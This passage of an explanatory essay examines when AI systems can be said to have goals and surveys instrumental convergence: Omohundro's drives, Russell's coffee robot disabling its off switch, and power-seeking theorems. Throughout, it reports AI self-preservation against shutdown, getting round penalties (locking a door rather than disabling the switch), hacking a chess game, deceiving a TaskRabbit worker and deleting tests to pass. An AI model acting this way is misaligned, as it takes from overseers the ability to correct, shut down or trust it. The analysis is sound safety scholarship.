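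Debris is a more serious problem. The random region soon settles into a field of debris, and almost any collision would wreck a machine built from known parts. The machine would also get little warning of approaching spaceships, because its scouts could travel no faster than the spaceships themselves. When Flint wrote, nobody knew how to clear such a field reliably, or whether it was possible. Enthusiasts took up the problem, and within a year one reported that a workable cleaning mechanism looked much more likely, though still unproven.

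If such a mechanism exists, it may count against the AI hypothesis. One critic argued that because the debris is statistically much the same everywhere, one procedure should work across the whole grid. Finding that procedure might take great intelligence, but its inventor could then build it into the starting pattern as a fixed routine. Flint replied that matter in our own universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet rearranging it seems to require something like an AI, and he asked why Life would be different.

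Another critic mentioned trees and bacteria, which started small and have transformed the Earth. Flint agreed that they belong with humans and future AI systems, and said he had almost called his idea the "life hypothesis". Including them makes the hypothesis easier to defend but much less informative, because "AI-like" no longer requires anything we would ordinarily call thinking. A fixed cleaning routine and an AI whose goal was to make a smiley face could leave the same grid, so we could not tell from the result alone whether anything had pursued it as a goal.

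## When an unplanned behaviour counts as a goal

There are three common accounts of what it takes for a system to have a goal. A glider has no goal under any of them, but whether a chess program has one can depend on which account is used.

### Three accounts of having a goal

On the *representation account*, a system has a goal if something inside it stands for an outcome and steers what the system does. On the *outcome account*, a system has a goal if it reliably brings about an outcome even when circumstances change, whatever is inside it. On the *prediction account*, a system has a goal if describing it as wanting the outcome predicts its behaviour better than any simpler description.

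The prediction account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We assume that a system has certain beliefs and desires, work out what it would be sensible for it to do, and predict that it will do that. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. We could take it towards anything, even a lectern. In Dennett's example, we treat the lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This tells us nothing about the lectern that we didn't already know, so it gives us no reason to credit it with desires.

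In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett used the Game of Life to argue that such descriptions can be more than convenient fictions. He held that a pattern is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing it piece by piece. Gliders are real patterns in this sense, although predictions about them fail when they hit debris. He then imagined a Life pattern big enough to be a chess-playing computer. One could predict its next move by calculating an enormous number of cells, but it would be far quicker to find the best move and assume the computer will make it. A being that could calculate every cell at once would not need this shortcut, but Dennett thought it would be missing a real pattern.

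### Five cases

Nothing inside a glider represents a destination, and a slight change can stop it. If we delete the top cell of the glider shown earlier, the other four become a beehive within three steps and never move again. We also can't predict anything more from "it wants to go down and to the right" than from "it moves one cell diagonally every four steps".

If someone opens a window in a room with a thermostat set to 19 degrees, the boiler runs for longer and the room stays warm. But if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the boiler stays off and the room gets cold. The number 19 controls the boiler, but it is a stretch to call it a representation of a warm room. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple case of a system with beliefs and desires, but we can already predict everything it does from the rule that it turns on the boiler when the sensor is below 19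 degrees.

In a 2011 thought experiment by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a robot drives around with a camera and fires a laser at anything that looks blue. "It fires at whatever looks blue to its camera" is simpler than "it wants fewer blue things" and predicts its behaviour better, although the robot may seem to want a world without blue things because fewer remain after a while. If someone projects a blue image onto a wall, the robot will keep firing at the image, even though this doesn't get rid of it. If someone puts a yellow filter over the camera, the robot will drive past blue things without firing and do nothing to remove the filter.

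A chess program has a scoring rule that represents how good a position is and guides its choice of moves. It wins in different ways against different opponents. Even a strong player often can't predict its next move, but can be confident that it will win. So on all three accounts, the program has the goal of winning, at least while it is choosing moves.

Finally, suppose someone asks an agent built on a language model to make a faulty program pass its tests. The goal is in the agent's input, but we can't tell from the instruction whether anything inside the network represents that goal and steers the agent from one step to the next. Such agents often, but not always, work around errors and missing files. Assuming that the agent is trying to make the tests pass is usually a far more practical way to predict its actions than calculating with billions of parameters. However, we may predict the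 same actions by assuming that it is continuing the text as a diligent programmer would, and the two assumptions may lead to different predictions only in unusual situations.

| System and supposed goal | Representation account | Outcome account | Prediction account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider: moving diagonally | No | No | No |
| Thermostat: a warm room | Barely | Within narrow limits | Hardly |
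| Robot: fewer blue things | No | Only in ordinary surroundings | No |
| Chess program: winning | Yes | Yes, on the board | Yes |
| Language model agent: passing the tests | Unclear | Often | Usually |

The accounts also differ on smaller tendencies within a system. Dennett reported a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helped predict the program's play, but nothing in the program represented that idea. The tendency came from the way the program chose its moves in general. The program therefore had this aim on the prediction account but not on the representation account. Someone who searches a program's code for unwanted goals relies on the representation account and would have missed this tendency.

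The outcome account has trouble with failure. A weak chess program may search for a win in every game and lose every time. It still seems to have the goal of winning, since its scoring rule explains its moves.

### The volcano objection

In a 2013 online debate, Rob Bensinger, who writes about the risks of AI, defended a version of the outcome account. To a critic who thought that drives such as self-protection would be hard to program, he replied that goals are just the outcomes a system tends to produce, especially when the system is too complex to model easily as a physical process. He argued that safety depends on which events an AI tends to bring about, not on what it "has in mind". If he is right, a system can have a goal that nobody programmed.

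Another commenter objected that volcanoes and protons would then have goals too. Bensinger had also described AI systems as modelling their environment, and the commenter asked why this should matter if only outcomes count. Bensinger answered that modelling was not part of his definition. His claim was empirical: a system that doesn't keep track of its surroundings won't be very good at bringing about anything unlikely across many different environments. The commenter found this plausible, but pointed out that explicitly representing the goal would help in the same way, and Bensinger had treated such a representation as irrelevant.

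The commenter was right that modelling does not fix the definition. Bensinger's reply also included a condition that does exclude volcanoes: a system has goals only if no better description of it leaves them out. "Pressure builds up until the rock gives way" describes an eruption better than any account of what the volcano wants. But in using this condition, Bensinger had moved from the outcome account to the prediction account.

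His point about modelling is more useful as evidence. A marble will roll to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point, but if someone drills a hole in the side, the marble may get stuck in it. A robot with a map of the bowl could plan a route around the hole. So if a system models its surroundings, we have some reason to expect it to reach the same outcome in situations nobody has tried. Representations of goals can matter in a similar way because, as the commenter noted, a system that corrects unwanted changes to its own goals needs some record to compare them with.

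### Do sorting algorithms have goals?

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and his colleagues think that goals can appear in programs much simpler than a chess engine. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied three textbook methods of sorting numbers. They use "goal" to mean a target state that a system can reach despite challenges, which is a form of the outcome account.

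In an ordinary sorting program, a single procedure moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues also wrote versions in which each of 100 numbers, which they call cells, follows its own copy of a rule. In their bubble sort, a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. The researchers then "froze" some cells so that they could not start a swap. When one cell was frozen but others could still move it, the bubble-sort array averaged zero errors over 100 runs. Nobody wrote any code to handle frozen cells, but the result follows from the rule, because whenever two neighbours are in the wrong order, at least one of them still works and will make the swap.

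Their bolder claim is that the algorithms show *delayed gratification*, meaning they move away from a goal in order to get closer to it later. In an example they take from the psychologist William James, two magnets separated by a piece of wood cannot do this, because they only pull straight towards each other. The researchers measured progress by the share of cells that were larger than their left neighbour. By this measure, bubble sort and insertion sort went backwards more when more cells were frozen. In the cell-by-cell version of bubble sort, the average delayed gratification score rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. Selection sort showed no clear trend.

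But most of that score was there without any obstacle, and it depends on how one measures progress. Here is ordinary bubble sort putting four numbers in order (the first number always counts as being in order):

| Numbers | Share in order relative to left neighbour | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 1 3 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

The first swap looks like a step backwards in the middle column, but every swap improves the last column. In bubble sort and insertion sort, each swap puts two neighbours in the right order without changing the relative order of any other pair, even if some cells are frozen. If we count pairs in the wrong order, these two algorithms never move away from the goal, so the apparent detour comes from the observer's choice of measure.

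Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that followed different methods. No cell could detect which method it or its neighbours were using, yet cells with the same method tended to gather together partway through the sort. In a mix of bubble sort and selection sort, the share of neighbours with the same method started at 50%, peaked at 72%, and fell back to 50% once the numbers were in order. Part of this rise may not come from the difference in methods, because the share peaked at 65% in a control run where both groups used the same method. The researchers suggest speed could explain the clustering. An array of selection-sort cells needs about 1,100 swaps, compared with about 2,450 for bubble sort, so selection-sort cells would reach their places sooner and the others would catch up later.

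In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, Levin says that a sorting algorithm is "not an explicit goal-directed loop at all". But he also says it felt as though he and his colleagues were uncovering hidden motivations, and suggests that cells may in effect prefer neighbours that behave predictably. If differences in speed explain the clustering, we don't need to assume a preference. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston thinks one may describe the cells as making inferences about their neighbours, but adds that the underlying principle just describes how such systems organise themselves.

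Hall (2026) criticises the experiments on another ground in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, an episode of his podcast. According to *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a short forum post by vladiim, he objects that once each number acts by itself, the researchers are no longer studying the original algorithm. This is a fair point about the clustering, which could not arise if one procedure moved all the numbers. It is weaker against the claim about delayed gratification, because Zhang and colleagues also measured that in the ordinary versions.

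*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, applies similar ideas to AI. It argues that even fairly simple systems can develop goal-directed abilities that nobody coded, and that engineers need tests that don't assume they know what they have built. That is good advice, and the sorting experiments support it to the extent that they reveal behaviour people had overlooked. They are much weaker evidence that the algorithms have goals of their own.

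### Telling goals from side effects and accidents

A side effect is something a system causes without working towards it. A chess program warms the computer it runs on every time it plays, but if someone cools the computer, the program does nothing to warm it again. An accident happens without any steady tendency behind it. We can distinguish a goal from both by changing the situation and seeing what the system does.

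Suppose the agent with the faulty program deletes one of the tests. We could make the test file impossible to delete. If the agent then hides the failure some other way, such as by changing what counts as a pass, it is probably working towards a clean report. We could also vary the program and the wording of the instructions. If the agent deletes tests in only one run out of hundreds, the deletion was probably an accident or a quirk of that situation. Finally, we could tell the agent that deleted tests will still count as failures. If it understands this and deletes them anyway, it is not doing so for the sake of the report.

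Removing the payoff can also distinguish an instrumental goal from a final one. The coffee robot disabled its off switch because this raised its expected utility to 0.95. Now suppose that a colleague is certain to bring the coffee if someone switches the robot off. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955

This is slightly better than 0.95, so a robot that wanted only the coffee would now leave the switch alone. If it disabled the switch anyway, it would either have another reason to stay on or not have understood the new arrangement.

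As this example suggests, the tests can mislead. A system may have the goal but lack the skill to get around an obstacle. A capable system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

An unexpected action on its own is weak evidence of a new objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that the action may exploit something the written objective left out. Or the system may be pursuing the intended task and failing because conditions have changed since training. For example, when Samuel's checkers program failed to finish off a won endgame, it had not acquired the goal of prolonging the game.

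### Over-reading what AI systems do

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that researchers have been too quick to find goals in AI systems. It examines studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want, and compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words to say something new. But researchers noted down the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs.

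Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in the research on AI. In one well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. In another study, models played chess against a powerful engine. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept was hacking. But the study also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse the engine, when it might equally have been playing badly.

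They also suggest replacing a menacing scenario with a harmless one that keeps the conflict between instructions. In some experiments, researchers instruct a model both to complete a task and to let itself be shut down, and it sometimes does one and sometimes the other. A model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and also told it that another was better. If it did, we would have less reason to think that the model in the shutdown experiments wanted to survive.

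Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss the risk of scheming. They accept that AI agents already form goals that people did not give them, such as downloading a software library to finish a coding task. But they object that many researchers describe their results in terms of what a model wants or understands without ruling out more mundane explanations. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, since we can infer little from the performance about the actor's own desires or behaviour off stage.

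A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised experiments agreed with much of this, especially that we need controls to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave. But the researcher argued that a single example can be enough for other purposes. One clear violation, for example, refutes the claim that a model always follows its guidelines. The researcher also thought that comparing a model to an actor supports talking about beliefs and desires. If a model plays characters, we can ask what those characters want, and the most important character is the assistant that people normally deal with.

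On the prediction account, this reply is largely right. If we can predict what the system will do from the assistant character's goals, it makes little practical difference whether those goals belong to the character or to the model playing it. But the predictions also have to hold outside the scenario that suggested them. A model that blackmails someone in an elaborate fictional scenario may never do so in ordinary work, and researchers can find out only by varying the scenario.

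Some accusations, such as deception, also depend on what is inside the system. Summerfield and colleagues point out that deceiving someone requires giving them false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the truth. A model that gives a wrong answer by mistake may produce exactly the same sentence as one that represents the right answer internally. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence that the model represents the right answer, such as its replies in other situations or its internal workings.

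## Goals that follow from the goal that was programmed

A system that plans can acquire a new goal by working out that it would help achieve the one it already has. The coffee robot's interest in its off switch arises this way. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any programmed goal would lead an intelligent system to the same few further goals, including protecting itself, acquiring resources and preserving its original goal.

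### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

He gives the reasoning more fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Suppose the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot raises its expected utility by preventing people from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its search, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. If someone changed its utility function to reward checkers as well, it would play less chess. That is a loss under its current utility function, so it has a reason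 to resist the change. The utility function gives no negative weight to theft or murder, so the robot has no reason to avoid them when they would help it win.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says that a system will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them". In an article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, he points out that the programmer did not explicitly build any self-protection into the robot. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he says that the argument doesn't apply to "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

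The argument concerns systems that choose actions by their expected results, and real systems may be much less orderly. Omohundro replies in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a system able to improve itself will become more orderly. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, wasting fuel. A self-improving system would have an incentive to remove such flaws, and a system without them behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because it requires that the system can find its own flaws and that removing them is worth the effort. Omohundro adds the condition that removing them should not take too many resources.

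The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

A glider in the Game of Life forms without any planning, whereas the chess robot guards its plug because its model of the world predicts that it cannot win games if it is unplugged. If we know the robot's utility function, options and model, we can predict this behavior without running the robot. Its self-protection is therefore not even weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, although the particular method it finds may be. Self-protection is much closer to what Samuel called a "subsidiary intention".

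Hibbard (2014) prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions" to "drives" or "goals". The term fits the coffee robot well, since the robot has one utility function and no separate urge to survive. It disables the switch because that action has the highest score. The word "drive" wrongly suggests that the robot would protect itself even when it gained nothing by doing so. But a robot that plans far ahead may well adopt staying on as an aim and search for ways to achieve it. Someone trying to switch it off will also face the same resistance whichever term is used.

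*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, Utrecht University, 2018) raises a more basic objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities its designers gave it to search, so it makes no sense to suppose that more computing power would lead it to act outside that set. This is correct about chess programs, but the options of Omohundro's robot include actions in the physical world. An AI agent that can run commands on a computer and send messages is between the two, and how far the argument applies to it depends on what it can do and what it can foresee.

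### What a penalty changes

To see what people on each side are claiming, it helps to simplify the coffee robot. Suppose that success is worth 1 and the robot always succeeds unless someone switches it off, which has a 10% chance of happening. Disabling the switch removes that chance but costs 0.02, perhaps because it delays the coffee. The expected utilities are

leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90

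disable the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

so the robot disables the switch. Now suppose the designers add a penalty, k, for disabling it. The second figure becomes 0.98 − k, and if k is more than 0.08, the robot leaves the switch alone. In general, if success is worth V, the chance of being switched off is p, and disabling the switch costs c, the robot will disable it when

pV > c + k

The penalty it takes to prevent this varies a great deal with the situation:

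| Value of success | Chance of being switched off | Leave the switch alone | Disable it, with no penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | None |
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.98 | More than 0.08 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.98 | More than 0.48 |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 99.98 | More than 9.98 |

Omohundro and Russell claim that if nobody includes a penalty like k, self-protection will be worthwhile for almost any goal. Their opponents claim that designers will include one. Both claims are compatible with the arithmetic. The two sides disagree about whether designers will penalize the right thing and make the penalty large enough in every situation the robot meets.

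Attaching the penalty to the right action may be the harder task. Suppose k is 0.2 but applies only to disabling the switch, and the robot can instead lock the door so that nobody can reach the switch, which lowers its score by only 0.05. Locking the door then scores 0.95, which beats 0.90. Omohundro gives a similar example on the Self-Aware Systems site, in which the chess robot learns that it can get money by robbing people at cash machines. If its designers make it averse to coming within ten feet of a cash machine, it can rob people from further away. If they make it value not taking things by force, it can hire someone else to do it.

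Omohundro still sees a use for penalties. He proposes that the first powerful systems place a low value on using any resources beyond a fixed pool, and a high value on shutting down in specified circumstances. People could use these limited systems to help design and test less limited ones. He and his critics therefore agree that designers can counteract the drives, but he expects this to take much more work than they do.

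### Are the drives extra complexity?

Alexander Kruel, the critic in the 2013 debate with Rob Bensinger, thought the drives would be harder to create than to prevent. Programmers can write down exactly what it means to win at chess. Kruel argued that self-protection and the efficient use of resources are vague by comparison, more like the aim of being better at mathematics than the leading mathematician Terence Tao. He concluded that the drives would add complexity, that designers would find them as hard to get right as any other goal, and that few would have reason to try. He thought an AI that had these drives but failed at its intended task would be like a self-driving car that was perfect at surviving crashes but somehow ran over as many people as possible.

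Bensinger answered that a complex phenomenon can follow from a simple hypothesis. The coffee robot example supports his point. The robot's utility function has one line, about coffee, and the designers have to add another to stop it from disabling the switch. The goal therefore has to be more complex for the robot not to protect itself.

Kruel's argument is stronger when applied to the rest of the system. Before a robot can protect itself by planning, it needs a model that connects switches, people and coffee, and a way to search through plans. Somebody has to build or train all of this, and in 2013 it was reasonable to think that would be very hard. The argument is less reassuring now, because language models learn much of the relevant knowledge from ordinary text without anyone setting out to teach it. Bensinger also warned against confusing the claim that a superintelligent AI would be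 too hard to build with the claim that it would be safe if someone built it, and most of what Kruel says about complexity supports only the first claim.

### The debate of September 2019

In September 2019, Yann LeCun shared an article that he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for *Scientific American*. They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. They also argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance. Several well-known researchers replied online, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

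Stuart Russell answered with a version of the coffee robot. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, there is some chance that a human will switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot will necessarily press the button, however small the chance, even though nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. He called this a simple mathematical observation, which is correct if pressing the button has no downside for the robot. In the notation above, Russell's example sets c and k to zero, so pV is larger than c + k for any positive chance p.

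His example shows that a survival instinct is not necessary for self-protective behaviour, so it defeats the argument from evolution.

But LeCun also said that anyone who built a superintelligent machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguard terms would have to be "unbelievably stupid", and compared it to building a car without brakes. He said designers would also keep a way to add new terms when unforeseen problems appeared. If that failed, people could physically attack the machine or build a second one solely to neutralise it. He thought the second machine would always win if it had similar computing resources.

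He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has brought the coffee. This is true of a task with a clear end. If U depends only on whether there is coffee on the desk by nine o'clock, switching the robot off at ten does not change U. The chess robot always has a reason to preserve itself, because it is supposed to win as many games as possible and can always win another.

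One of LeCun's replies, that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, fails for a robot like Russell's. His evidence was that non-social animals such as orangutans do not show dominating behaviour. The claim may be true of animals, but a robot that maximises expected utility gives an instrumental goal exactly as much weight as its contribution to the final goal, so an advantage of 0.08 is enough to determine what the robot does.

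Zador questioned whether switching off the human would be the best plan. Unless the robot were omnipotent, people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In effect, he was arguing that c is far larger than Russell assumed, and in many realistic cases he would be right, since a robot with a 10% chance of being switched off has little reason to start a fight it might lose. He added that an omnipotent robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. That would save the human's life, but the robot would still be protecting itself, and Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

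Russell's main answer to the proposal for safeguards was that people already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. LeCun had said that Facebook, where he worked, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He meant this to show that people can correct an objective, but Russell took it as proof that a capable company had chosen a bad one for a system that reaches billions of people. The example supports both points. Facebook could correct the objective because its system did nothing to prevent the change, and a system that had a reason to preserve its goal might be harder to correct.

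Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the dispute depended on whether people can solve the problem of misaligned values, and he was not sure they can. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. He also worried that even if safeguards existed, somebody might leave them out through greed or foolishness, and that future systems might be intelligent enough to foil attempts to give them safe objectives. LeCun replied that equally powerful systems could set those objectives. Bengio answered that learned scoring systems of this kind tend to be biased, and that training another system against a fixed one does not work well.

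Alexander Turner, who was then trying to prove results about instrumental convergence, later called the debate "really, really confused". He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and thought that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, including that people choose the AI's objective and need not choose one that rewards seeking power. But he complained that nobody had identified the right question, which was how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that training will produce it, given the environment and what we believe about the objectives an agent might have. Russell had shown that self-protection is optimal for one objective in one environment, and LeCun had pointed out that other objectives are available, but neither said how common each kind of objective is.

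### What researchers have proved

The first attempt to prove something more general came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide a universe into regions, one of which contains people. An agent uses resources to act in each region, and it can also collect resources there. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and it always follows the best strategy available.

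Their main result concerns a region the agent doesn't care about. Suppose the agent can collect resources there without using up more than it gains, and these resources would allow a better outcome elsewhere than it could otherwise achieve. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The proof is that a strategy that leaves the region alone can do no better than the best outcome without those resources, and the agent loses nothing by disturbing the region.

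They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in its own region and doesn't care about the people's region:

```
                          people's region    agent's region
start                         1 0 1 0            0 0 0 0
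if it spares the people       1 0 1 0            X X 1 1
if it does not                X X X X            1 1 1 1
```

The agent gets four 1s instead of two by burning everything the people have. Caring about them a little would not stop it. In this example, the agent would spare their two 1s only if each counted for more than half as much as a 1 of its own, and it would still burn their 0s if its own region counted for more. Another of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems shows that, in general, concern for a region prevents interference only if it outweighs what the agent could gain elsewhere. The penalty k in the coffee example has to meet the same condition.

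Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model to answer the suggestion that powerful AI systems would simply trade with people or leave them alone. The agent will trade only when trading yields more than taking, and richer resources elsewhere do not protect the region where people live, because the agent can use both. They acknowledge that the model is very simple. The agent is in effect omniscient and stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely. They also acknowledge that the theorems may have little bearing on what a system with limited abilities would find and do.

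In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask how common power-seeking is among possible objectives. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The agent's actions determine the probability of each next state, and a reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

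Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and it will stay forever in whichever room it picks. If we draw each state's reward independently from the same range, each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward. A very patient robot will therefore switch itself off under only about a quarter of the possible reward functions. A robot that cares only about the next step compares being off with being in the corridor, so it is equally likely to choose either.

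We can reach the same conclusion without treating the rewards as random. If a reward function makes being off the best final state, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the three rooms makes that room the best instead. So each reward function that favours being off has three counterparts that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that similar symmetries exist in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, and that in these environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

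They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measure it by

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in state s and V\*(s) is the most total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. The average is over reward functions, and the factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

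We cannot conclude anything from this about an objective that somebody has chosen with care. A reward function that gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else makes switching off optimal, and a large enough penalty for disabling the switch has a similar effect. The theorems also concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left learned policies for future work. Turner has since warned against the misconception that a reward function is the goal of the system trained on it.

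### Gallow's smaller set of biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also asks what an agent with random goals would do, but reaches a much weaker conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assumes that we don't expect her to prefer any particular outcome to any other, and that learning how much she likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much she likes the rest. Then, for any acts A and B in a single decision, she is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A.

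For the coffee robot, this would mean an even chance of disabling the switch. The earlier calculation gave a different result because it took the robot's desire for coffee as given. Sia's desires are random, so she is as likely to want the coffee not to arrive as to want it to arrive, and she may also care whether she disabled the switch.

Gallow finds three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for two equally likely outcomes. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires and towards choices that lead to more choices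 later.

The last bias resembles what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow argues that it is not a bias towards survival or power. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with a round of roulette, so the bias may lead her to risk her life. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation, resource acquisition or self-improvement. He adds that a bias can make a choice *more* likely without making it likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either.

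The three sets of results need quite different assumptions:

| Work | About the agent | About its goal | About its situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | It finds and follows the best strategy | It values each region separately and places little or no value on the one it exploits | It can gain more resources there than it uses, and they enable a better outcome elsewhere |
| Turner and colleagues | It follows an optimal policy | Its rewards depend on states, and we count rearrangements of them equally | One choice leads to a copy of the options that the other offers, and more |
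| Gallow | It is perfectly rational | Its desires are random and independent across outcomes | For some of the results, outcomes include the choices that led to them |

Random goals are a way to represent ignorance about what an agent wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also uses them this way, defining a convergent goal as one that an agent with a randomly generated utility function would probably pursue. But developers do not choose goals at random, and Gallow grants that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform it than to want something arbitrary. When we know the goal, the options and their drawbacks, as with the coffee robot, we can calculate the best action, and it hardly matters what an agent with random desires would have done. The random models matter more if we don't expect to know a system's goals. Even then, whether they predict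 self-preservation depends on the choices the agent faces.

### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom reasons that if something would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent will probably pursue it. Gallow objects that becoming a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try, because he values the time it would take more than the money. A common reply is that a superintelligent AI could acquire such things with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there will be few is already assuming something about the AI's desires. The figure of 0.02 in the coffee example is an assumption of this kind.

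Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The next is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the existing arguments, including the theorem of Turner and colleagues, do not establish the strongest claim.

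The first two claims hold for the coffee robot, because staying on would help it and it will disable its switch if there is no penalty. But disabling a switch does not disempower humanity. For the robot to do that, it would also need to have far more drastic options, those options would have to raise its expected utility even after accounting for the risk of failure, and nothing else it values could outweigh the gain. Russell's version meets all these conditions because the robot can easily switch off a human by pressing a button and cares about nothing except coffee.

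Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would have such narrow goals. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living human a tumour to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that an AI system need not interpret an instruction as crudely as the chess robot would, so designers may not have to foresee and penalise every bad method separately. It is weaker evidence about what such a system would do, because a model gives up nothing by giving the right answer to a question about tumours. The example also doesn't show how a model would handle less obvious conflicts, such as whether to delay a shutdown until it has finished a task.

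### Necessity, accident and time

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Willem Fourie (2025) asks what sort of thing an instrumental goal is. The paper starts from Aristotle's view that natural things have ends of their own, while artefacts have ends that people impose on them. Wood has no natural tendency to become a bed, for example, but once someone decides to make a bed, it has to be stable and roughly horizontal. Aristotle calls this *hypothetical necessity*, because the requirement holds only given the end. Fourie argues that, in the same way, if people train a system to plan over long periods and then use it where resources are limited, acquiring resources can become necessary even though no designer specified it.

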